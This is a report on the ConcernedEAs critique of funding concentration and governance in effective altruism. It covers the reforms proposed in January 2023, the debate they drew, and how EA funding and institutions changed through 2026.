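# ConcernedEAs on funding concentration and governance in effective altruism

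## Who paid for effective altruism, and who wrote the post

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with given resources. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and donors in the United States who wanted evidence that charities worked. By 2022, most of its money went to health in poor countries, farm animal welfare, growing the movement itself, and reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who work on existential risk are longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time.

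On 17 January 2023, about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, writing as ConcernedEAs, published *Doing EA Better* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Among many other things, they argued that EA depended on a few very rich donors and that a small, connected group made its decisions without answering to anyone. Whether they were right depends partly on whose money it was and who approved the grants, which varied a good deal between institutions.

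### The funders and the institutions

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest grantmaker in effective altruism. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who plan to give away virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes. Its co-chief executives, Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, oversaw specialist staff who looked for projects in their fields and recommended grants. Moskovitz and Tuna had a say in who led the organisation. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that he and Karnofsky had been discussing Karnofsky's eventual departure with the couple since 2018. Beyond the law that binds any American foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna were accountable to no one for how the organisation was run.

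More than half of Open Philanthropy's 2022 money was for charities that GiveWell had picked. GiveWell is a research organisation that looks for cost-effective programmes in global health, such as malaria prevention. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, put the amounts at $100 million for 2020, $300 million for 2021 and $350 million for 2022. Open Philanthropy set the total, and GiveWell's researchers chose the charities.

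The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead ran it, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded effective altruism. At launch, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million within the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. The team chose the grants and answered to the foundation, which in practice meant answering to Bankman-Fried.

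A second large funder gave applicants another place to apply, but its team's views were not very different from Open Philanthropy's. When a reader of the launch announcement asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy's work, a team member replied that "our background worldview is very similar" and pointed to new methods of finding projects.

The FTX Future Fund's team was most excited about regranting, a method in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget from which they recommend grants. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* argued that large funders do not always know of the best opportunities and that people with other contacts might. The trial began with about 20 regrantors and grew by April to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Regrantors sent their recommendations to the team, which screened them for possible harm, conflicts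 of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants.

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, published the first results. Most regrants went to opportunities the team would not otherwise have known about. On the other hand, more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a single grant, and the team would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by value, without any special deference to the regrantor. The totals are telling too. Regrantors accounted for 168 of the fund's 262 grants and investments but only $31 million of its $132 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the team funded 69, for about $26 million. The staff's own 25 picks took $73 million. So the scheme spread out the search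 for projects far more than it spread out the money, and the team kept the final say throughout. (One regrant, of $100,000, paid for the prizes in a contest for criticism of effective altruism.)

The staff's picks included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker. Fortune (2022) reported that Longview's website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Both men also helped to run the funder, though this overlap is not evidence that either gained from the grant.

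EA Funds instead pooled donations from many people into several funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made grants largely for work on existential risk. Each fund's managers chose its grants, and donors who disliked their choices could stop giving but had no vote on them. The money was not wholly independent of the big donors, because EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* names Open Philanthropy as its largest institutional donor. In October 2022, staff were relying on a public database of grants instead of the comprehensive reports managers used to write, so donors could find out who had received money more easily than why. *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* explains that the change was mainly to save time.

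EA Funds was part of Effective Ventures, a federation that also included the careers advice service 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the EA Forum and the movement's main conferences. Effective Ventures' trustees were legally accountable to charity regulators and were not elected by the movement. The federation was mostly a recipient of money. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling $11.4 million, according to the grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support*.

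### How much each gave in 2022

Nobody published a complete account of EA funding for 2022, so any total is a piece of arithmetic on the funders' own reports, which overlap. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants that year, by Berger's count, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. GiveWell raised $603 million between February 2022 and January 2023. Of this, $350 million (58 percent) was Open Philanthropy's money and so belongs to both totals. Individual donors gave $228 million (38 percent), and effective altruism groups the remaining $25 million or so. Taking out the overlap and adding the Future Fund's figure gives a rough picture of the three largest streams on record:

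| Source of money | Amount, 2022 | Share of these three | What the figure leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | over $650 million | about 63% | GiveWell had not yet directed about $146 million of the Open Philanthropy money it held |
| GiveWell's other donors | about $253 million | about 24% | Money raised, not money granted; the year runs to January 2023 |
| FTX Future Fund | about $132 million | about 13% | Covers only the months to June 2022 |

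These shares differ greatly between causes. GiveWell's other donors, mostly individuals, gave about $253 million to global health in 2022. Existential risk received far less from outside the two big funders. About 30 percent of Open Philanthropy's funding through 2022 went to its longtermist portfolio. If the same proportion held for 2022 alone, the portfolio received roughly $195 million that year, and possibly more, because longtermist grants grew. The Future Fund gave $132 million, and other funders gave far less. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* ranks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, as the second-largest funder of AI safety after Open Philanthropy. The fund spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022.

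*Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public records from August 2022, counts $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63 percent for global health. It lists $139.5 million for longtermist work in 2022 up to that point, which a commenter split into $97 million from FTX and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. That split overstates FTX's share, because Open Philanthropy announces its grants months late and its published record then ran only to about June. The tally is stronger evidence on money for the movement's own organisations. The Future Fund had put some $34 million into that category in a few months, more than the roughly $30 million that all funders together had given in 2020 and 2021.

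The totals also depend on which grants are counted and how. The compiler of the 2022 spreadsheet left out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants, for causes such as criminal justice reform. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) includes those grants, adjusts for inflation, and removes the overlap with GiveWell in a different way, and its totals differ. The earlier count also omitted grantmakers such as Longview and Founders Pledge. A commenter on the update pointed out that many ordinary foundations give to the same charities, so "EA funding" has no clear boundary. A wider definition would shrink Open Philanthropy's share, most of all in global health and much less in existential risk research, where few outside foundations gave.

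### The collapse of FTX

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, but the exchange could not pay them because much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing, in an open letter reported by Fortune (2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They expected the fund to fail to honour many grants it had already committed, which could leave some grantees without a salary. The regranting trial ended with the fund. Staff had planned to review the trial systematically after October, but FTX collapsed in November.

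In the comments on the letter on the EA Forum, a former Alameda employee wrote that they had been told people raised concerns about Bankman-Fried with EA leaders after a bitter split at the firm in 2018. The employee made clear that this was second-hand, and others in the thread disputed parts of what had happened at Alameda. Another commenter, from an organisation called Lightcone, had thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest and had warned colleagues about him. Lightcone still took a Future Fund grant, partly because the commenter expected FTX money to give it more freedom to pursue its own aims, and partly so that other funders would have more to spend elsewhere.

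The other great fortune was shrinking too. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022, and a planned $500 million for GiveWell's charities was cut to $350 million. Yet Open Philanthropy's total grants rose. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) plotted its annual spending against Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and found little correlation, though Karnofsky had doubts about the Bloomberg numbers. A fall in a donor's wealth therefore does not translate directly into smaller grants overall, but GiveWell's charities did get $150 million less than planned.

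Open Philanthropy opened a programme for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. It also paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much it could afford, and did not lift the pause until 30 January 2023. *Doing EA Better* appeared during the pause, when the Future Fund, the other large funder of existential risk work, had already gone.

### The post and its authors

Most of the authors worked on existential risk, so they drew most of their examples from the part of the movement where money was most concentrated. They described themselves as committed effective altruists and wrote, unpaid, "out of love for the community". Most of them either held precarious jobs that depended on grants or lived on savings while they applied for funding.

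Some members of ConcernedEAs had worried about the movement's direction since 2017. By their account, each had reached most of the criticisms alone before finding that others agreed, and conversations in the summer of 2022 led them to write. The draft grew from about a dozen bullet points to more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it by the time FTX crashed, and they finished the final draft on the day in January 2023 when a scandal broke over an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If that chronology is right, the core of the critique predates the crash, though the published version uses FTX as an example throughout. Outsiders have only the group's word for which passages were written before the crash.

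The post has three parts. In "Epistemics", ConcernedEAs argued that the movement was too uniform in forming its beliefs, deferred too much to senior figures, relied too much on rough numerical estimates, and was closed to criticism of its foundations. In "Expertise & Rigour", they complained that EA trusts blog posts by prominent members over peer-reviewed work and ignores whole disciplines relevant to its problems. "Governance & Power" covers donors, conflicts of interest, and decisions they called centralised, opaque and unaccountable. They saw the three as connected because the people who hand out money also influence which ideas are taken seriously.

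ConcernedEAs wrote that their criticisms applied to certain parts of EA, often influential ones, and not to everyone in it. The ten or so contributors did not all agree with every point. Some thought the text went too far, and others thought it did not go far enough. Some claims rested on personal experience and had no citations, which makes them harder to check than the claims about published grants. The group offered more detail on request, as far as anonymity allowed.

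ConcernedEAs stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, their access to EA events and their chances of further funding. In a later comment, they said they would change their minds if they saw hard-to-fake signals that public criticism was safe and, above all, a much wider range of views among those who decided on grants and hiring, but not on the strength of assurances from senior people.

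## January 2023: the proposed reforms and the objections to them

ConcernedEAs ended *Doing EA Better* with a long list of suggested reforms. They called the list preliminary, asked readers to explain which ideas would fail, and marked the ones they were less sure of with an asterisk. Many items came, sometimes word for word, from Carla Zoe Cremer, who had earlier written a critical paper with Luke Kemp on existential risk research. After funders said on the EA Forum that they wanted to support work critical of the movement, Cremer sent them a short draft called *EA Structural Reforms*.

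The main proposals on money and power fall into four groups. The deadlines are ConcernedEAs' own rough estimates.

| What would change | Reform | Deadline | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of money | Split Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and other big funders into smaller independent bodies | 3 years | |
| Sources of money | Each institution halves its reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires | 5 years | |
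| Sources of money | Funders publish a list of sources they will refuse | 6 months | |
| Grant decisions | Make EA funding decisions collectively | 5 years | |
| Grant decisions | Give out a share of the money by lottery | none | yes |
| Institutions | Settle strategy, funding and hiring policy by democratic process | 3 years | |
| Institutions | Members elect leaders and can recall them | none | |
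| Institutions | Consider referenda on the most consequential decisions | none | |
| Safeguards | Institutions publish all their funding sources, with amounts | 6 months | |
| Safeguards | Protect whistleblowers | 6 months | |
| Safeguards | Report conflicts of interest in grantmaking in detail | none | |
| Safeguards | Leave about five years between receiving grants and working for a funder, and the reverse | none | |
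| Safeguards | Study whether to appoint an independent ombudsman | 12 months | yes |

A funder could adopt all these safeguards and still choose every grant itself. The other three groups of proposals would move money or power away from the people who held it, and drew most of the objections.

Halving an institution's reliance on EA money is difficult. Suppose a charity has a budget of $10 million, of which $8 million comes from Open Philanthropy. To reduce that share from 80 to 40 percent, it could replace $4 million of Open Philanthropy's money with money from elsewhere, or keep the full $8 million and raise its outside income from $2 million to $12 million. Cremer and ConcernedEAs both wanted charities to have to convince people outside the movement that their work was good. But ConcernedEAs also wanted funders to be more selective about donors, and suggested refusing money from cryptocurrency,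 gambling and fossil fuels. One commenter, who wrote "I really value my bednets!", replied that building a large base of small donors takes many years, and that a movement that accepts only money from unobjectionable sources will spend much of that time waiting for funds.

Splitting Open Philanthropy would not reduce anyone's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, who would still fund every part. It would give rejected applicants another place to apply but, as with the Future Fund, that would help less if the new staff think much like the old.

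ConcernedEAs were also more confident in some ideas than Cremer had been. Cremer put ideas she was "pretty sure about", including collective funding, on list A and ideas that deserved research first on list B. List B included taking strategy, funding and hiring decisions away from chief executives, but ConcernedEAs gave that proposal a three-year deadline and no asterisk.

### Cremer's plan for collective funding

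The plan for grant decisions is the most developed item in either document. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A funder picks a safe cause area and sets aside several small pots of money, each with a different method of deciding collectively. ConcernedEAs suggested rotating panels and various forms of selection by lot.
2. Subject experts take part in every method, with extra weight where appropriate.
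3. In parallel, random samples of EAs evaluate the decisions of one existing funding committee.
4. Before each decision, participants collect the arguments and weigh them in public.
5. They then vote, by simple majority, quadratic voting or another rule.

Who could vote would depend on the cause and the type of decision. Sometimes the vote would be limited to experts and a random sample of EAs, and sometimes it would be open to any EA "or beyond".

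The random review panels are the modest part of the plan, because the committee keeps its power and only has to face reviewers it did not pick. Cremer did not specify what happens when a panel disagrees with the committee about a grant, how much an expert's vote should count, or what result from the small pots would justify handing over the rest of the money within five years. She offered to write out her reasons if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time. Putting the idea on list A meant hiring someone full time to work out the options and implement one, so it is probably fairest to read the plan as a brief for that person.

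The voting rule alone can change who gets funded. In quadratic voting, each voter has a fixed budget of credits, and casting n votes on one option takes n² credits, so each extra vote takes more credits than the last. In an invented example, nine panellists must choose between funding a lead-paint survey and a vaccine-storage study, and between two training courses. Five of them mildly prefer the survey but care more about the courses. The other four care only about the vaccine study.

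By simple majority, the survey wins 5 to 4. Under the credit system, each panellist instead has 25 credits to spread over both decisions. The five survey supporters each cast three votes for the survey (9 credits) and save the other 16 for four votes on the courses. The four vaccine supporters each use all 25 credits to cast five votes for their study. The vaccine study wins the money by 20 votes to 15. The survey supporters could have won 25 to 20 by using all their credits on the survey, but then they would have had no say over the courses.

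This is an improvement only if people who feel strongly tend to be well informed. Quadratic voting would let the four put more weight behind anything they know about vaccine storage, but it would also let one of them put more weight behind a friend's application.

Lottery funding involves no vote. Reviewers would remove the worst proposals and those made in bad faith, and the funder would draw winners at random from the rest. This idea does not appear in Cremer's draft, and ConcernedEAs marked it with an asterisk. A grantmaker's taste or friendships could affect only the first cut, but a brilliant proposal would have the same chance as one that barely passed. ConcernedEAs gave no trial results and asked for a comparison with ordinary grantmaking. A lottery suits such a comparison because chance alone decides who wins the draw, and a funder could follow both winners and losers. For research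 on existential risk, though, it is hard to know what the funder would measure.

### The evidence for deliberation

ConcernedEAs said that better decision-making structures were supported by extensive research and by success stories, mostly from public policy. Taiwan has addressed polarised issues using Pol.is, an online tool that gathers many people's opinions and finds points of agreement. Countries "from Ireland to Mongolia" have used sortition assemblies, in which a representative random sample of the population hears evidence, deliberates, and then decides or advises.

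These cases are some evidence that randomly chosen people can handle a hard question and reach a result that others accept. They are much weaker evidence that such people would choose grants well. A national assembly considers laws that its members and their neighbours will live under, and part of its job is to make the outcome legitimate. A grant panel has to guess which project will prevent more deaths, usually among people who are not on the panel. It could be good at reaching legitimate decisions and still be mediocre at predicting which project will prevent more deaths. Ireland also had a known population to sample from, which EA does not have.

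ConcernedEAs argued more broadly that diverse, egalitarian groups think better. John Halstead, a researcher who wrote one of the longest replies to the post, cited a paper finding that a group's performance depends mainly on the intelligence of its individual members, and another listing the costs of diverse teams. In response, ConcernedEAs conceded that the evidence in the literature is mixed and that they had been sloppy to recommend diversity along "essentially all dimensions".

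ConcernedEAs also claimed that worker self-management suits mission-driven work better than top-down management. Halstead called this clearly false, arguing that a few cooperatives in the Basque region do well but almost every other company has a board in charge. He added that cooperatives have a reason not to grow, because each new member dilutes everyone else's vote. ConcernedEAs replied by citing Wikipedia, free software and Mondragon, the best known of the Basque cooperatives. Neither side offered strong evidence, because the rarity of cooperatives among companies doesn't show how they would do as charities, and a handful of famous successes shows only that self-management can work, not that it works better.

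### The donors' consent

Nobody could apply any of these reforms to Open Philanthropy's money unless Moskovitz and Tuna agreed. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, which appeared on the Forum in the same week as the critique, argued that reformers had two ways to get their way, both with serious problems. They could try to persuade Moskovitz, which would probably fail. Or EA organisations could jointly refuse his grants, which would mean asking tens or perhaps hundreds of people to risk their livelihoods, and would also deter new donors. The post also claimed that Karnofsky and Berger were better at choosing grants than almost any other EA, let alone a panel drawn by lot.

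Buck Shlegeris, who had been a grantmaker at one of the EA Funds and placed himself in the "social cluster of powerful EAs", said more bluntly that the reforms had not happened because nobody who could make them happen wanted to. He did not think that EA organisations saw themselves as carrying out the community's wishes, or that they should. He wrote that handing power to people who disagree with you may well cure an echo chamber, but so would giving half of Open Philanthropy's money to a randomly chosen Frenchman. He told ConcernedEAs to persuade the people in charge by addressing their actual reasons for disagreeing, win over the people those leaders wanted to hire, or start rival organisations, which he said he would respect far more than complaints.

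Other commenters objected that Shlegeris had put all the work on unpaid critics and none on the people whose job was to improve the movement. One said that hardly any Forum post has to include a plan for getting its ideas adopted. Shlegeris later granted that it might have been bad to dismiss the arguments without explaining why. He was surely right about who held the power, but that was ConcernedEAs' original complaint. They had written that reform would require "the consent of those most empowered" by the current structures.

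The proposals also raised a moral question about whose money it is. A commenter on the same post argued that successful donors are the lucky few among many people who tried to get rich for the cause, and that those who do the work have a better claim to the funds than the post's title suggests. Berger doubted that only the community would have such a claim. He wrote that the usual moral case for democracy supports control of resources by a much wider public, not by a self-selected group of altruists. Another commenter did not see why an EA should have more say over bed nets than the people of Kenya. Berger was more convinced by the argument that additional decision-makers would make better choices, but he thought it supported regranting or forecasting tournaments more than voting.

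Moskovitz was less opposed than his defenders. He had read Cremer's proposal and "seriously considered" it. He said he had a selfish interest in it because he did not like having the responsibility. He gave it up because he could not work out who would vote.

### Who would get a vote

Moskovitz had asked Justin Rosenstein how to define an electorate. Rosenstein had co-founded the software company Asana with him and left to start a group that favours government by lottery. He thought there was no good way to do it except by geography or by including the whole world. Moskovitz worried that people would join to capture the money, and that membership fees would not stop them. He gave the example of the Sierra Club, the American environmental group, which he said had narrowly escaped a hostile takeover in 2015.

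Halstead had the same worry. He wrote that with about $10 billion at stake, all sorts of people would want a say, and that spending on engineered pandemics, AI and farm animals would fall close to zero. Another commenter objected that "whoever controls the voter registration function would ultimately control the money."

ConcernedEAs replied to both men that they had never proposed a vote for anyone who asked. They suggested some combination of tests:

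- keeping the Giving Pledge for a certain time
- working at an EA organisation
- building local communities
- donating a set amount or share of income
- taking an active part in EA Global, the movement's main conference

They argued that hardly anyone would spend years under "deep cover" in the movement for a small chance of a seat on one panel advising on part of one fund.

That protects reasonably well against a lone infiltrator, but not against an organised group. If a faction makes up a fifth of the people who qualify, it will fill a fifth of the seats on average, and on a small panel it will sometimes get many more. Random selection does nothing to change this, so the protection has to come from making it hard to qualify. The institutions under scrutiny also control some of the suggested tests, so the current leadership would help to pick its own judges. The Centre for Effective Altruism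 ran EA Global, and Open Philanthropy's grants paid for many of the jobs.

Moskovitz also feared that a wider electorate would choose popular causes over neglected ones. He noted that a climate change fund was among the top-rated funds on the website of Giving What We Can, an EA group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. This is weak evidence about Cremer's plan, in which voters would first hear from experts and debate in public. ConcernedEAs asked him whether he would change his mind if someone solved the eligibility problem, and what he would count as success in a small experiment.

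### Outsiders and the mission

ConcernedEAs wanted institutions to hire more people from outside the movement and to let their staff run them. Larks, another commenter, objected to combining the two ideas, because if an organisation hires many people who are not EAs and gives them control, "you don't have an EA org any more". More generally, Larks thought the proposals tended to remove whatever was distinctive about the movement, leaving one more small left-wing organisation among many.

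A reply to Larks suggested ways to avoid the problem. An organisation could screen applicants for some commitment to its goals, limit the number of outsiders, require large majorities for certain decisions, or bring in experts as contractors without a vote. It could also keep a board of committed EAs with the power to step in. Alternatively, some organisations could try staff control while others hired more outsiders, with none doing both. ConcernedEAs had said that new hires should care about doing the most good, which Larks left out.

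Most of these fixes seem workable, but the proposed board is awkward. If unelected trustees can overrule staff who stray too far, the trustees still decide what counts as too far. That may be a good way to run a charity, but it is fairly close to how Effective Ventures already worked.

### What comparable charities do

Another commenter asked why EA should meet a standard that nobody applies to its peers. World Vision, a charity with a budget of about $1.2 billion, does not to the commenter's knowledge host a message board where everyone scrutinises its leaders' decisions. The Gates Foundation probably does not set aside part of its budget for opposition research, as ConcernedEAs wanted EA to do through a "counter foundation"* within 12 months. Most large funders do not crowdsource their big decisions. The commenter thought that if mature organisations have considered these options and rejected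 them, that is some evidence against adopting them.

That comparison is relevant to elections and opposition research, but much less so to the safeguards. ConcernedEAs described some of their transparency measures as standard practice elsewhere, and Halstead, who disliked nearly everything else in the post, agreed that EA organisations should move towards ordinary standards of governance. ConcernedEAs also preferred to compare EA with other movements, since it is a movement as well as a set of charities, and movements often hold votes. They noted that even Marxist-Leninist parties frequently have leaders whom the members can elect and recall. The Sierra Club's example supports both sides, because its voting members make it accountable but also made it vulnerable to a takeover.

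The opponents were more open to a small trial than the tone of the argument suggests. Halstead proposed letting EAs run one of the EA Funds democratically to see whether anyone would donate to it, though he would not. The post on donors' money described more community input into EA Funds as a reasonable compromise, since Effective Ventures was much more of a community project than a private foundation was. Moskovitz wondered about an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation, with Open Philanthropy still making the final decision. None of these ideas requires anyone to hand over $10 billion, and all are close to the small pots of money and review panels in Cremer's first steps.

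The ConcernedEAs proposals lacked detail. In *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, Jason (2023) complained that debates about governance and the concentration of power had often been unhelpful because the proposals were vague, and suggested raising a modest sum to pay people to work some of them out properly. Jason had written most of this before ConcernedEAs published, but the criticism also applies to them, since they set a deadline for democratic control of every EA institution without settling who would vote.

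## 2023 to 2026: what happened to the money and the reforms

Later in 2023, one of the movement's most prominent figures, MacAskill (2023), estimated in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70 percent of the money for building the movement, excluding the FTX Future Fund's past grants. A movement-building project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably needed Open Philanthropy's support. Effective Ventures, where MacAskill was a trustee, housed most of this work. All 17 people he named as senior figures, including himself, had held posts at Open Philanthropy or senior posts at Effective Ventures. About 30 senior people usually met once a year.

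So far this is close to what ConcernedEAs had described, but in MacAskill's account nobody was in charge. Effective Ventures alone had two boards, two chief executives and a director for each project, and the directors wrote their own plans. He called the movement a "do-ocracy", in which whoever wants something done does it. One of his examples was Probably Good, a careers service whose founders thought 80,000 Hours was lacking in important ways. They didn't need permission to compete with 80,000 Hours, which encouraged them, but they did get money from Open Philanthropy, the movement's dominant funder.

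MacAskill also wrote that when something went wrong, often no one was formally responsible for it, and no one was responsible for making sure that someone was. He was nervous about publishing this because readers might think he was disowning responsibility. It is a fair description of a loose network, and more or less what ConcernedEAs meant by a lack of accountability. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether to do anything about the problem than about the facts.

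He himself thought the movement should become somewhat less centralised, though he was very unsure. In favour of centralisation, a central body could deal better with people who behave badly, and is easier to break up later than to build. But he thought competition improves organisations, and he worried that the founders' early beliefs would harden into doctrine. Above all, he doubted that anyone could centralise the movement. He expected around half of Effective Ventures' projects to become separate legal bodies within a year or two, and planned to leave its British board after 11 years. He did not propose elections or votes on grants, and he thought a membership system like the Sierra Club's would be extremely hard to set up.

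MacAskill wanted more large donors, a new regranting programme funded by Open Philanthropy or another big funder, and more people giving from their salaries. He argued that small donors had more influence than they might think, because Open Philanthropy limited its share of some organisations' budgets. If it will pay for at most half of a charity's budget, and the charity raises another $100,000 elsewhere, Open Philanthropy can add the same amount, so the outside donors have in effect moved some of its money. But MacAskill did not expect any new donor to match Open Philanthropy in movement-building. He wrote that wealth is so unequal that one funder or a handful will probably always provide most of the money.

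### Good Ventures cuts some causes

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes and, by default, not to enter new ones in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5 percent of its annual grants but were a much larger loss for the people affected. Good Ventures stopped funding research on wild animals and on farmed insects and shrimp, and it declined to fund work on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost support in all of these areas, although another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support its insect work through 2026.

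Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum that the problem was his time and energy, not money. He had to make decisions about every cause and defend them, which he found hard when he wasn't convinced. He had long considered funding insect welfare instead of helping chickens, cows or pigs, but nobody had persuaded him yet. He would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over. He had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

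Small fields lost their main source of funds because one donor had lost enthusiasm. This is good evidence for ConcernedEAs' claim about dependence, and in one way better evidence than the FTX collapse, because nobody had committed fraud or run out of money. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was open to funding work on digital minds again.

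Someone from Lightcone was less forgiving. They had spent years on two programmes meant to bring in other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund the work and repeatedly discouraged it. Another commenter thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, whose money those programmes gave out, to pay for them himself. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. He wrote that when FTX appeared, he had felt the movement was finally getting a plurality of funders. He also accepted that his decisions had had an unintended chilling effect, though he did not say that anyone had punished a critic. This matters because ConcernedEAs had stayed anonymous partly for fear of losing funding, and the largest donor was now taking that worry seriously.

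### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy had always intended to advise other donors once it could spend Good Ventures' money well, and the 2024 cuts led it to start sooner. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that its programme areas would become funds open to other donors, and invited donors who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to contact it. It already had a ten-person team for this work. It modelled this approach on the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which began when an outside donor suggested pooling money to fight lead poisoning. Twelve funders eventually committed over $125 million to that fund.

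Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. That was more than double the 2024 figure.

Coefficient has done less to spread out the decisions. A donor to one of its funds chooses the cause, and Coefficient's staff look for the grants. Donors who want to choose individual grants can ask for a list of options, which Coefficient also draws up. Coefficient did give up some control over the balance between causes. In its Forum announcement, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), it accepts that outside donors may divide their money differently than its staff would. Still, ConcernedEAs had wanted several independent funders to replace the one big one, and Coefficient remains one big funder that now serves more donors.

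### How concentrated the money was by 2025

Public data on EA grants is incomplete enough to mislead the people who compile it. The 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* first showed grants falling steadily after FTX collapsed. The compiler withdrew that conclusion after commenters supplied missing figures for Longview, Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy's unpublished grants.

Giving What We Can published a fuller count in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. Moore (2026) surveyed more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money for cost-effective charities and found that the total grew by about 60 percent in a year. The figures below are Moore's rounded numbers, and the shares are calculated from them.

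| Who directed the money | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $650 million | 54% | about $1 billion | 50% |
| GiveWell, without Coefficient's money | about $200 million | 17% | about $490 million | 25% |
| Everyone else | about $340 million | 28% | about $490 million | 25% |
| Total | about $1.2 billion | | about $2 billion | |

Excluding the money Coefficient received from others, Good Ventures gave roughly $550 million in 2024 and $800 million in 2025. Its share of the total fell from about 46 to about 40 percent, even though its giving rose by nearly half. These shares are not comparable with the 2022 shares given earlier in this report, which covered only three funders. Ordinary donors helped lower Good Ventures' share, and Moore estimated that their number grew from about 69,000 to 86,000, with some double counting. Founders Pledge, which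 asks entrepreneurs to give away part of their proceeds, grew from about $25 million in 2022 to about $180 million in 2025.

Moore estimated that about 30 percent of the 2025 total, or $600 million, went to reducing global catastrophic risks, a slightly wider category than existential risk. Coefficient gave about $500 million of that, which was about half of its own giving and roughly five of every six dollars in the category. Everyone else together gave about $100 million, roughly the same as in 2024. These percentages are very rough, and Moore produced them with help from an AI model, but the gap between Coefficient and everyone else is too large to be explained by rounding.

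Coefficient's new donors did not change this much either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. So the field where most members of ConcernedEAs worked probably depended more on Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025 than in 2022, when the Future Fund was also giving on a large scale.

The movement's own organisations had not found a replacement for the big donor either. An EA Funds staff member wrote that the fund's income had become less certain after November 2022 and that staff spent much more time raising money. Moore named Coefficient as the largest funder of charities that support other charities. Coefficient's budget for careers and effective giving was about $10 million a year and tripled in 2026.

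### The Anthropic donors

By late 2025 many people in the movement expected new money from employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Many of these employees knew effective altruism well and were about to become rich. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, posted on the Forum on 10 December, jenn (2025) recalled that in the spring of 2022 members had begun to worry that easy grants were attracting people who only pretended to care. FTX collapsed before they had got far with that discussion. jenn feared that the same problems, which had never fully gone away, would get worse when the money came back.

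A commenter thought conflicts of interest were the greater danger. For instance, charities that hoped for money from AI company staff might stop supporting a pause in AI development without anyone asking them to. The commenter suggested that organisations disclose how much they receive from people who work at a leading AI company or hold much of their wealth in one, and cap that share of their budgets. They added that groups that advise on AI policy should probably refuse large gifts of this kind. Another commenter, who had known Bankman-Fried, gave an example of how strong such incentives can be. Even after the crash, they had been reluctant to insult him in case he became powerful again.

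A sceptic in the thread doubted that the movement would ever handle the money, arguing that Moskovitz and Tallinn had managed their own giving and that a sensible Anthropic billionaire would do the same.

The sums soon became much larger. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were pledging to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) valued the pledges at about $38 billion, when the company was valued at $380 billion. Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) put the founders' commitment at $112 billion at that valuation. If they gave away 2 percent of it each year, their annual giving would exceed the total Moore counted for 2025.

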